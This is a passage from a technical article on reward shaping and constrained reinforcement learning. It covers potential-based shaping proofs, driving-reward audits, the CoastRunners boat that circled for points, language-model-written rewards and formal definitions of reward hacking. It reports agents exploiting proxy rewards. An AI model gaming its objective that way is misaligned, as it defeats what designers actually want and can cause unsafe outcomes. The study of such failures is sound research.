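Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the added term is not a discounted difference of potentials, then some environment exists in which it changes the best policy. (The designer can always multiply all rewards by a positive constant as well, which changes nothing.)

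An undiscounted example shows why. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. A difference of potentials adds $\Phi(C)-\Phi(A)$ on both routes, because B's potential cancels. Any signal that gives the two routes different totals favours one of them. If it gives 2 for the direct route and 3 for the route through B, the agent trained on it takes the route through B even in an environment where the direct route is truly better by 0.5. A designer who knows nothing about the environment can't rule that case out. The bicycle's bonus fails in the same way, and so does a one-sided distance penalty, which penalises approach without cancelling the penalty on retreat.

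*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to designers who know which states can follow which, provided the graph of possible moves satisfies certain conditions, so this knowledge doesn't necessarily give them more choice. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes several further changes that leave the best policy unchanged when the designer knows the exact probabilities. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the designer can add 5 to the reward for reaching the first and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching the second, because the average stays the same. But if the probability of reaching the first state later rises to 60%, that action gains an unearned reward of 1 on average.

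Another way around the converse is to let the bonus depend on the history of the episode. Bahrpeyma reviews Generalized Reward Matching, which accepts bonuses of any form and subtracts each one in full, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. The agent still gets the bonuses early, but they cancel out of the total and so don't distort the choice between policies.

### Faster learning in a grid

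Ng and colleagues tested their method on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1. An attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. For the potential they used a rough estimate of the true value of each square,

$$\Phi_0(s)=-\frac{\text{number of squares to the goal}}{0.8},$$

on the reasoning that an attempt to move towards the goal gains about 0.8 squares on average. The agent learned faster with this potential than without shaping, and it also learned faster with a potential half as large.

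A step towards the goal raises the potential by 1.25, so its shaped reward is +0.25. A step away from the goal gets −2.25. An attempt to move towards the goal has an average shaped reward of about $0.8\times1.25-1=0$, and every other choice has a negative average. The shaped reward therefore distinguishes good moves from bad ones after a single step, whereas the original reward is −1 for every move. In general, if the potential equals the true optimal value of each state, the shaped problem has an optimal value of 0 everywhere, and the agent only has to find the actions whose immediate shaped reward is 0 on average.

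In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential started at −90% of the estimated length of the whole task and rose by 20% of that length with each flag. Shaping with this potential also sped up learning, as did a more carefully tuned estimate. A designer can therefore reward subgoals without creating an incentive to repeat them, as long as the rewards come from a potential.

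### A head start on the value estimates

Four years later, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a much simpler procedure has the same effect. Wiewiora compared two learners that each keep a table of value estimates $Q(s,a)$. One receives the shaping reward in addition to the true reward, while the other receives only the true reward but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every table entry for state $s$. Given the same experiences, both tables change by exactly the same amounts.

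Suppose both learners are on the bicycle at the second position in the row, with no discounting. The shaped learner's table is all zeros, while the unshaped learner's table has 3 for the second position and 6 for the third. Both ride forward to the third position. The shaped learner receives $-1+3=2$, and because its table values are zero, its error is also 2. The unshaped learner receives $-1$, so its error is $-1+6-3=2$. The same cancellation occurs at every later update.

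The tables still differ by $\Phi(s)$, but that offset is the same for every action in a state. Most common rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, so under these rules the two learners also behave identically. Examples are the greedy rule, the greedy rule with occasional random actions, and the softmax rule, which picks actions with higher estimated values with higher probability.

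Potential-based shaping is therefore a set of initial guesses about value, which experience then corrects. This is why it can't change the final policy but can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that when initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. He recommends that designers who use tables set the initial values instead of changing the reward. Choosing initial values state by state is much harder with a neural network, so shaping remains useful there, although Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it is still exactly equivalent to setting initial values.

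### The same sum for costs

Nothing in the algebra requires the signal to be a reward. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove the result for costs, and trace an early form of it to work by Porteus in 1975. If the designer adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the cost at each step of an episode with $N$ steps, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the sum telescopes:

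$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(c_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t c_t\;+\;\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)\;-\;\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent's actions can't affect the starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$, but they do affect where the episode ends, and so $\Phi(s_N)$. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when it ends at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

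For an ordinary reward problem that is enough, because only the ranking of policies matters and the starting potential shifts them all equally. A constrained problem also has the fixed limit $d$, and a policy is feasible only if its expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ stays within it. With zero potential at the end, the shaped cost is $J_C(\pi)-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)]$, so the same policies remain feasible only if the designer moves the limit to

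$$d'=d-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s_0)].$$

In the room-crossing example, the robot incurs a terminal cost of 1 for entering the forbidden zone, with a limit of 0.05 and no discounting. The potential is a rough estimate of the risk that the robot will enter the zone, and it starts at 0.2. In one run, the robot drifts towards the zone, which raises the estimate to 0.5, then turns away, which lowers it to 0.1. In another run, the robot keeps going, the estimate reaches 0.9, and the robot enters the zone.

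| Run | First stretch | Second stretch | End of episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns away | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Enters the zone | +0.3 | +0.4 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 | 0.8 |

Both totals are 0.2 below the true costs of 0 and 1, and each stretch has added to or subtracted from the robot's cost. A policy that enters the zone with probability $p$ has an average shaped cost of $p-0.2$, so the designer has to lower the limit from 0.05 to −0.15. If the limit stays at 0.05, the robot can enter the zone in one episode out of four and still meet it.

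The error can also make the limit too strict. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the zone in metres, so that moving closer adds cost and moving away subtracts it. If the robot starts 3 metres away, every policy has a shaped cost of at least 3, and the limit has to become 3.05. Under the old limit no policy is feasible, and the Lagrange multiplier rises throughout training.

Changing the cost limit can't make up for a nonzero potential at the end of an episode. Suppose two policies start where the potential is 0.2. The first breaks the rule in 4% of episodes and always stops beside the zone, where the potential is 0.3. The second breaks it in 10% and stops far away, where the potential is 0. If the designer leaves those end potentials in place, the shaped costs are $0.04+0.3-0.2=0.14$ for the first policy and $0.10-0.2=-0.10$ for the second. Any limit that allows the first policy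 therefore also allows the second, which breaks the rule more often.

Two implementation details can also break the cancellation. A refund is a negative cost, so software that clips costs at zero would remove the refunds and keep the penalties. The shaping term also has to use the same discount factor as the limit. If the limit applies to the undiscounted cost but the shaping term uses 0.99, each step in a state with a potential of 0.5 leaves a refund of 0.005. After 100 steps in that risky state, the refunds add up to 0.5, half the cost of a violation.

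Designers can avoid all of this by shaping only the reward. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) shapes the reward with a potential built from the requirements about reaching the target and comfort, and keeps the safety requirements as constraints. The set of feasible policies can't change, because the cost is untouched. But the agent gets no extra help in learning which actions are dangerous, which is the hard part when violations are rare.

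### What happens before training ends

The theorem applies only to finished policies. It doesn't cover training time or the number of violations during training. Suppose the designer of the room task uses a reward potential that rises towards the far door. The robot then gets shaping rewards for heading straight through the forbidden zone. It may eventually learn to go around, but it could enter the zone hundreds of times first.

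A potential on the cost could reduce violations during training if it is accurate. By Wiewiora's equivalence, using a risk estimate as a potential works like starting with a cost table that has high values near the zone, so the robot is cautious from the start. If the estimate is too low near a hazard, the robot lacks that caution there. If it is too high on a lawful path, the robot may avoid the path for a long time.

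Even a perfect potential doesn't ensure fast learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the learner's initial estimates. When those estimates started at −1 or +1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to settle.

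The cause is a mismatch between the shaped rewards and the initial estimates. The first time the agent visits a state, an action's estimate rises if its shaped reward is above $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial estimate of −1, this threshold is −0.05, so the estimate for a slightly bad move can rise, and the agent repeats the move. With an initial estimate of +1, the threshold is +0.05, so at first the estimates fall even for the best moves, which have a shaped reward of 0.

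Müller and Kudenko corrected the mismatch by adding a constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This changes nothing in theory, but in their experiments it determined whether the agent succeeded on the grid. It also improved results on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley.

On the version of the grid with a cost of 1 per step, however, the correction exposed a weakness of the zero end potential. With a discount factor of 0.95 and initial estimates of 0, the correction lowers every other potential by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for any step that ends the episode. Episodes also ended after 250 steps, wherever the agent was, so running out of time added the same 20. Some runs found the goal very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

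There may also be a limit to how much a potential can help. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) measures learning difficulty by how much reward an agent gives up while travelling between the two states that are hardest to connect. Under certain conditions, shaping changes this measure by at most a factor of two, because it subtracts from the return journey whatever it adds to the journey out. Gupta and colleagues' larger savings in mazes came from using a hint to direct exploration and cap the value estimates, which goes beyond adding a potential to the reward.

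### Why designers often use other forms

Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode has a drawback when success is rare. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers a task whose only reward is for reaching a goal. With zero potential at the end, every episode from the same start that misses the goal has the same shaped total, however close the agent came. The paper's method therefore keeps the potential at the end, even though this may change the best policy. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the resulting bias as $\gamma^H\phi(s_H)$ for an episode of $H$ steps. Discounting makes this bias negligible only in very long episodes.

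The same consequence limits how much shaping can help with a terminal safety cost. For a given starting state, potential-based shaping only adds a constant to the episode's total reward, and the simplest policy-gradient methods use only that total. A learner benefits from shaping only if it uses the rewards from individual steps, for example through a critic that updates after each step.

In robotics, designers mostly reward the agent for the level of a quantity rather than for changes in it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a comparison on a simulated humanoid, calls this direct reward shaping. A robot that should keep its body upright gets a reward at every step for how upright it is, whereas the potential-based version would reward it only for becoming more upright. The direct form is simple to write and keeps rewarding good posture, but it makes posture part of the objective. Sometimes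 the designer wants to change the objective. For example, keeping a margin around a forbidden zone may be worth a longer path if the sensors are unreliable, and potential-based shaping can't create a lasting preference for that margin.

Much of what designers know is also hard to express as a potential. "Don't brake sharply on a wet road" is advice about an action, but a potential depends only on the state. Even when a potential can express the advice, discounting can penalize progress. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 10 to 10.1 receives a shaping reward of $0.99\times10.1-10=-0.001$.

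A designer who has no good potential can let the agent learn one during training, for instance from its own estimates of future cost. Bahrpeyma explains that the cancellation survives if each step uses the potential that was current on leaving the old state and the one that was current on reaching the new state:

$$F_k(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s).$$

Many algorithms store past steps and train on them again later. If the software then recomputes only the arrival term with a newer potential, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both terms with the same current potential restores the guarantee for that version of the potential. But the shaped reward then changes whenever the potential does, and the theorem does not establish whether a neural network will learn reliably from a changing reward.

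## Hand-written dense rewards that were exploited

The bicycle agent that circled to collect its bonus has a well-known counterpart in a video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, though most players see the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

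The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored higher than a boat can by completing the course normally. Its score was on average 20% higher than those of human players.

Ranked by score alone, this agent would have placed above people who finished the race, but a log of finishing times would have made the failure obvious. Rewarding each target only once per race would have removed the reason to circle, but the score would still not have accounted for finishing or collisions.

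### Driving rewards under which a crash beats parking

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them shaped their rewards, for example with bonuses for overtaking or penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. The behaviour these rewards encourage usually goes with good driving, but not always. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The review examined ten of the publications closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of the eight explained which part of the reward was the true objective and which part was there to help learning.

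Knox and colleagues then compared the total reward for two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher total than staying parked.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely. On Knox and colleagues' scale of collision damage, which runs from 0 to 1, total damage subtracts 0.00002. On a 1-kilometre route, a car that accelerates to 60 km/h, then leaves its lane completely and crashes at the halfway point scores about $500+3-2=501$, compared with 0 for the parked car.

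All seven rewards that failed this test included shaping, and the two that passed did not. This suggests that shaping may contribute to the failure, but the shaping terms were not always to blame. The CARLA reward has a large term for progress and only a tiny penalty for damage, and progress is arguably part of what the designer wants. Even a reward that contains only the car's true objective can fail in the same way if the designer sets the crash penalty too low.

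For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. One of these rewards, from a paper on crossing intersections, gave −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and used the paper's time limit of 20 seconds.

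| Trip | Time charge | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Waits until time runs out | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Let $p$ be the chance of a safe crossing. Driving and waiting score the same when

$$-1=0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{9.1}{10.9}\approx0.835.$$

The reward therefore favours driving as long as the car makes more than about five safe crossings per crash. At about 20 metres per crossing, this threshold is one collision every 110 metres.

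By the same equation, the break-even crash rate for a collision penalty of $C$ is $1.8/(C+0.9)$. To bring it down to one crash in 1,000 crossings, the designer would need a penalty of about 1,800 instead of 10. The small dense time penalty, meant to stop the car from dawdling, also raises the break-even rate. In scenes with a blocked view, the paper allowed 60 seconds, so the penalty for waiting is 3 instead of 1. If nothing else changes, driving then yields more reward than waiting at crash rates up to about 35%, roughly double the earlier 17%.

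Even the strictest of the nine rewards had a break-even crash rate about 2,000 times as high as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of the crash rate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17.

These calculations use assumed speeds and route lengths, and they sum rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. They also test the rewards rather than the cars trained on them, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game. But different assumptions are unlikely to close a gap that large.

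One reason to set collision penalties low is that an untrained car crashes constantly, and if every crash brings a large penalty, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. A Lagrange multiplier also adjusts the penalty's weight during training, but it does so to bring the policy within a stated limit.

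### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, in which they trained an agent, looked at what it did, adjusted the reward and trained again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people do this on a small task with a known true metric. All of them had used reinforcement learning in research or studied it in depth, and 17 were PhD students.

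In the task, an agent moves for 200 steps around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate in the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and stays thirsty until it drinks. The true metric counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. As a reward, this is 1 on those steps and 0 on all others, so it is sparse but not terminal.

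Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from the true metric, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true metric as the best policy for the sparse reward. It did for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. The other 53% of participants had therefore written a reward for a different task, and many of them would not have noticed if they had trained only on an easy layout.

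One participant's reward was −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the reward ranks the four conditions in a plausible order. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller grid. Once thirsty, the agent has to walk back for nine steps at −1 each instead of the 0.3 it would get by staying at the water, so it loses 11.7 in total. Each step of being neither hungry nor thirsty gains only 0.7 over staying, so the agent would need about 17 such steps to make up the loss. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, and the walk to the food takes up most of them.

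The positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty causes the problem because the agent can collect it indefinitely. Most participants (83%) chose reward values by ranking how good each condition was. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time.

Booth and colleagues also tested whether participants had fitted their rewards to one particular algorithm by retraining agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted the final choice as overfitted if, under at least one algorithm, an earlier attempt beat it by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid on easy layouts, 15 had overfitted by this measure.

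In one case, a participant's earlier reward led to 138,092 fed steps under DDQN, a common deep learning algorithm, while the final choice led to 1,031. That is about 28 fed steps per 200-step episode, compared with 0.2. The final reward may have worked well with the participant's chosen algorithm, which Booth and colleagues replaced with their own standard versions. But it didn't transfer to the standard version, which matters to anyone who reuses a published reward or compares algorithms on it.

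In a larger test without participants, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple learner did on the true metric. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 correlated only 0.07 with the ranking at 0.8. They also compared 107 of the participants' rewards under four algorithms. The true metric was the best reward for two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C.

### Rewards written by language models

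The sparse metric did well in that study partly because the task is easy enough that an untrained agent will sometimes eat by chance. On harder puzzles, an untrained agent may never succeed, and shaping can then determine whether it learns at all. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaped rewards as code for such puzzles, then trained agents with PPO and measured how often they solved the puzzle. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs.

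| Puzzle | Sparse reward only | Model's first attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Search a corridor with a locked room | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Cross a strip of lava through a gap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

Shaping made the first two puzzles solvable, but agents did best on average without it on the last two. The lava puzzle is the closest to a safety problem because the agent has to avoid a hazard. The model's first attempt at shaping lowered the success rate there by 26 points. However, results varied widely between runs.

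Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the first attempts. In some, the model had made mistakes about the software, such as mixing up the numeric codes for the actions. In others, small bonuses at every step outweighed the reward for solving the puzzle. One reward for the key-and-door puzzle gave 0.02 for each step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

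A bonus at every step favours long episodes because solving the puzzle ends the payments. Suppose success pays 1, every step before it pays 0.02, and the discount factor is 0.99, as in these experiments. An agent that finishes after $n$ steps receives

$$0.02\cdot\frac{1-0.99^n}{1-0.99}+0.99^n=2-0.99^n.$$

This total rises with $n$. It is 1.18 for finishing after 20 steps, 1.63 after 100 and 2 for never finishing. With a time limit of at least 89 steps, circling until the end earns more than finishing at step 20. Finishing early is better only if the bonus is below 0.01. Turning earns no bonus, so a real circle earns somewhat less. A penalty at every step has the opposite effect and can make an early crash attractive, which is the incentive that Lange and colleagues ruled out for their pole.

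A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as one for picking up the key, can't accumulate in this way, but Wang and colleagues note that it can still change which route is best.

To repair faulty rewards, they trained an agent for 500 episodes and measured its average shaped reward and success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate below 20%, the software sent the language model a warning that the agent might be exploiting the reward, and the model rewrote the code, up to three times. The table's fourth column shows the results with the revised rewards.

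The warnings may have contributed little. Given only the two measurements and a request to improve the reward, the model reached 68.6% on the key-and-door puzzle and 11.5% on the corridor puzzle. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%, and the remaining gap to the full method was not statistically clear. Wang and colleagues then gave three language models the list and a complete description of the software before their first attempts. In six comparisons across two puzzles, none of the further gains from revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the designer about typical errors beforehand.

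The exploitation warning also produced false alarms. In a test with only three runs per condition, removing the warning raised the average success rate on the corridor puzzle from 71% to 100%. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The warning therefore appeared after every trial, and the language model removed parts of the reward that had been working.

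### When two rewards can disagree

In each of these cases, someone found a particular flaw in a particular reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could write a proxy with no such flaw. They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi'),$$

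where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the policies' expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, an improvement on the proxy can never make the true result worse.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable. The proxy sometimes gives two plans the same score when their true rewards differ, but it never scores the worse plan higher. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

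The proxy that rewards cleaning two rooms is safe when the robot follows fixed plans, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Under this proxy, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen scores 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same total or both rank all policies in the same order. This is because a policy's total is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Freely adjusting the action probabilities can shift those frequencies slightly in many directions. Outside the two exceptions, at least one of these shifts raises one total and lowers the other.

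The result holds for any set of policies that includes all small variations around some policy. It therefore still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies with at most a little randomness. Correctly implemented potential-based shaping is an exception because it preserves the ranking of all policies.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies, every reward has at least one useful partner reward that is neither equivalent to it nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent can learn quickly from the partner reward.

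### A terminal cost is a proxy too

The theorem covers any reward that depends on the current state and action, whether dense or sparse. This includes a terminal cost if the state records whether the agent has broken the rule. If the terminal cost reliably measures exactly what the designer cares about, it is the true objective and there is no proxy to hack. But a forbidden zone is usually a proxy for something else, such as the risk of injuring a person who works there.

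Suppose the risk grows with the time the robot spends in the zone. One policy enters in 5% of episodes and stays for 40 steps. Another enters in 6% and leaves after one step. Their expected terminal costs are 0.05 and 0.06, but the expected time in the zone is 2 steps for the first policy and 0.06 for the second. A limit of 0.05 on the expected terminal cost would allow the more dangerous policy and rule out the safer one.

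A hackable cost can still be useful as a constraint. Skalse and colleagues compare complete rankings of policies, whereas a limit only separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. If a proxy cost never understates the true cost, any policy that keeps the proxy within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, even if the two costs rank policies differently.

The distance penalty can provide such a bound. A robot that starts 3 metres from the zone incurs a penalty of at least 3 before it can enter, so its chance of entering is at most a third of its expected penalty. Limiting the expected penalty to 0.15 therefore keeps that chance at or below 5%. But a robot that passes half a metre from the zone without entering incurs a penalty of 2.5, so under the same limit it could almost never take that route and would have to give up most of the task.

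A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversals that training would never reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ignores climate change, but the robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning its task. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts as hacking any case where a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. Knox and colleagues' parked car is a similar reference point.

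In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) measured how often agents hacked rewards that were dense or sparse, closely or loosely aligned with the true objective, and simple or complex. They ran all eight combinations 15 times in each of five custom environments, for 600 runs in total. Hacking was 18.7% less frequent with dense rewards than with sparse ones, and 31.2% less frequent with close alignment than with loose alignment. It was 9.4% more frequent with complex rewards than with simple ones.

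The effect of density is the opposite of what the boat and the bicycle might suggest, but the evidence for it is weak. The counts of hacking appear to come from the study's own detectors, and about 23% of their alarms in this experiment were false. One detector is triggered by a falling correlation between the proxy and the true reward within windows of 50 steps. A sparse reward is zero throughout most of these windows, so sparsity itself may set off the detector. The environments were also artificial, and the study didn't test safety costs. The larger effect of alignment is easier to believe, but it is close to true by definition because a loosely aligned reward leaves more to exploit.

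### Checking a dense reward against the true metric

Designers can train on a dense reward and still catch such exploits by judging the finished policy by the true metric. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the two separately and reporting both totals. Booth and colleagues similarly propose defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Checking how often the boat finished would have revealed its exploit, and Wang and colleagues found the agent that walked in circles by checking the success rate.

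For a safety rule, the terminal cost can serve as this check, which keeps its strength and avoids much of its weakness as a training signal. The check still needs thousands of episodes when violations are rare, but the designer runs it only once for each finished candidate, whereas an agent that learns from the terminal cost needs this kind of evidence throughout training.

A policy that passes the check halfway through training could still fail it at the end. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The result can also depend on the test conditions, as with the rewards that worked only when food and water were close together. A designer who keeps adjusting the dense reward until the policy passes can fit it to those conditions, so the final check needs situations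 not used for tuning.

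## Safety Gym: a distance penalty in place of a violation signal

The driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed combined progress, shaping and safety in a single number. Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released in 2019, has a reward for the task and a separate cost for breaking rules. This separation makes it convenient for testing the effect of replacing a sparse cost with a dense one while leaving everything else unchanged.

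Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides around a flat floor and has one control for turning and one for driving, Car steers with two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. It has to avoid hazards (circles on the floor that it can enter), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The software rearranges the layout before every episode, so memorising one route doesn't help. Ray and colleagues provide 18 environments with safety rules, covering two obstacle densities.

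The task reward is dense. In the version that He and colleagues used, the robot earns the distance it moves towards the goal, loses the distance it moves away, and gets 1 for arriving, so it can't collect reward by circling as the bicycle did. The default cost is an indicator, so it is 0 whether the robot is half a metre from a hazard or five metres away.

### Two algorithms with a limit of zero

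Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced CPO, an algorithm that tries to respect the cost limit at every update. From the current policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_R\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

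The first condition uses the cost advantages $A_C$ to predict whether the new policy will stay within the limit. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the prediction is reliable only for nearby policies. If no policy within that distance seems to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost regardless of the effect on reward.

PPO-Lagrangian combines PPO, which restricts how far one update can move the action probabilities, with the adjustable multiplier on cost from the first section. It changes this multiplier gradually from one update to the next, whereas CPO computes a new one at every update. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept to its cost limits better than a Lagrangian method did, but OpenAI found the opposite on Safety Gym.

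He et al. trained both algorithms with cost limits of 0.5 and 0. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost settled at about 0.5. With a limit of 0, both algorithms still had violations after training had converged. He et al. noticed that the cost oscillates around the limit, which may explain much of the failure. Episodes below a limit of 0.5 can offset episodes above it, but no episode can have a cost below 0 to offset a violation.

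CPO's theoretical guarantee doesn't exclude this either. It allows the true cost of the next policy to exceed the limit by up to

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With the settings He and colleagues used, a $\delta$ of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the allowance is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. That is a worst case, but it is far too loose to promise zero violations.

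He et al. then tried negative cost limits, which no policy can meet. CPO came close to zero violations with a limit of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but it lost a lot of task reward because the limit is violated at every update, so CPO only optimizes for lower cost. PPO-Lagrangian performed about the same as with a limit of zero. A negative limit makes its penalty on cost grow slightly faster but adds no information about which actions lead into a hazard.

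The cost in these experiments also carried slightly more information than an indicator. He et al. describe it as an indicator, but the formula in their appendix makes it increase with the robot's depth inside a hazard. The robot could therefore use the cost to learn how to get out of a hazard, but the cost was still zero everywhere outside.

### A charge for every approach

Next, He and colleagues trained on the dense cost from the first section, $\max(\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t,\,0)$, where $\ell_t$ is the distance to the nearest hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned less task reward. PPO-Lagrangian took longer, but it came near zero violations by the end of training and earned satisfactory reward.

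The formula explains why CPO lost, because it penalizes the robot for approaching a hazard even if it never enters, and doesn't cancel that penalty when the robot moves away. The table compares several trips under this cost and under a two-sided version, $\ell_{t-1}-\ell_t$, which cancels the penalty as the robot moves away. Both calculations set the distance to zero inside a hazard and ignore discounting.

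| Trip | Breaks the rule | One-sided cost | Two-sided cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | No | 0 | 0 |
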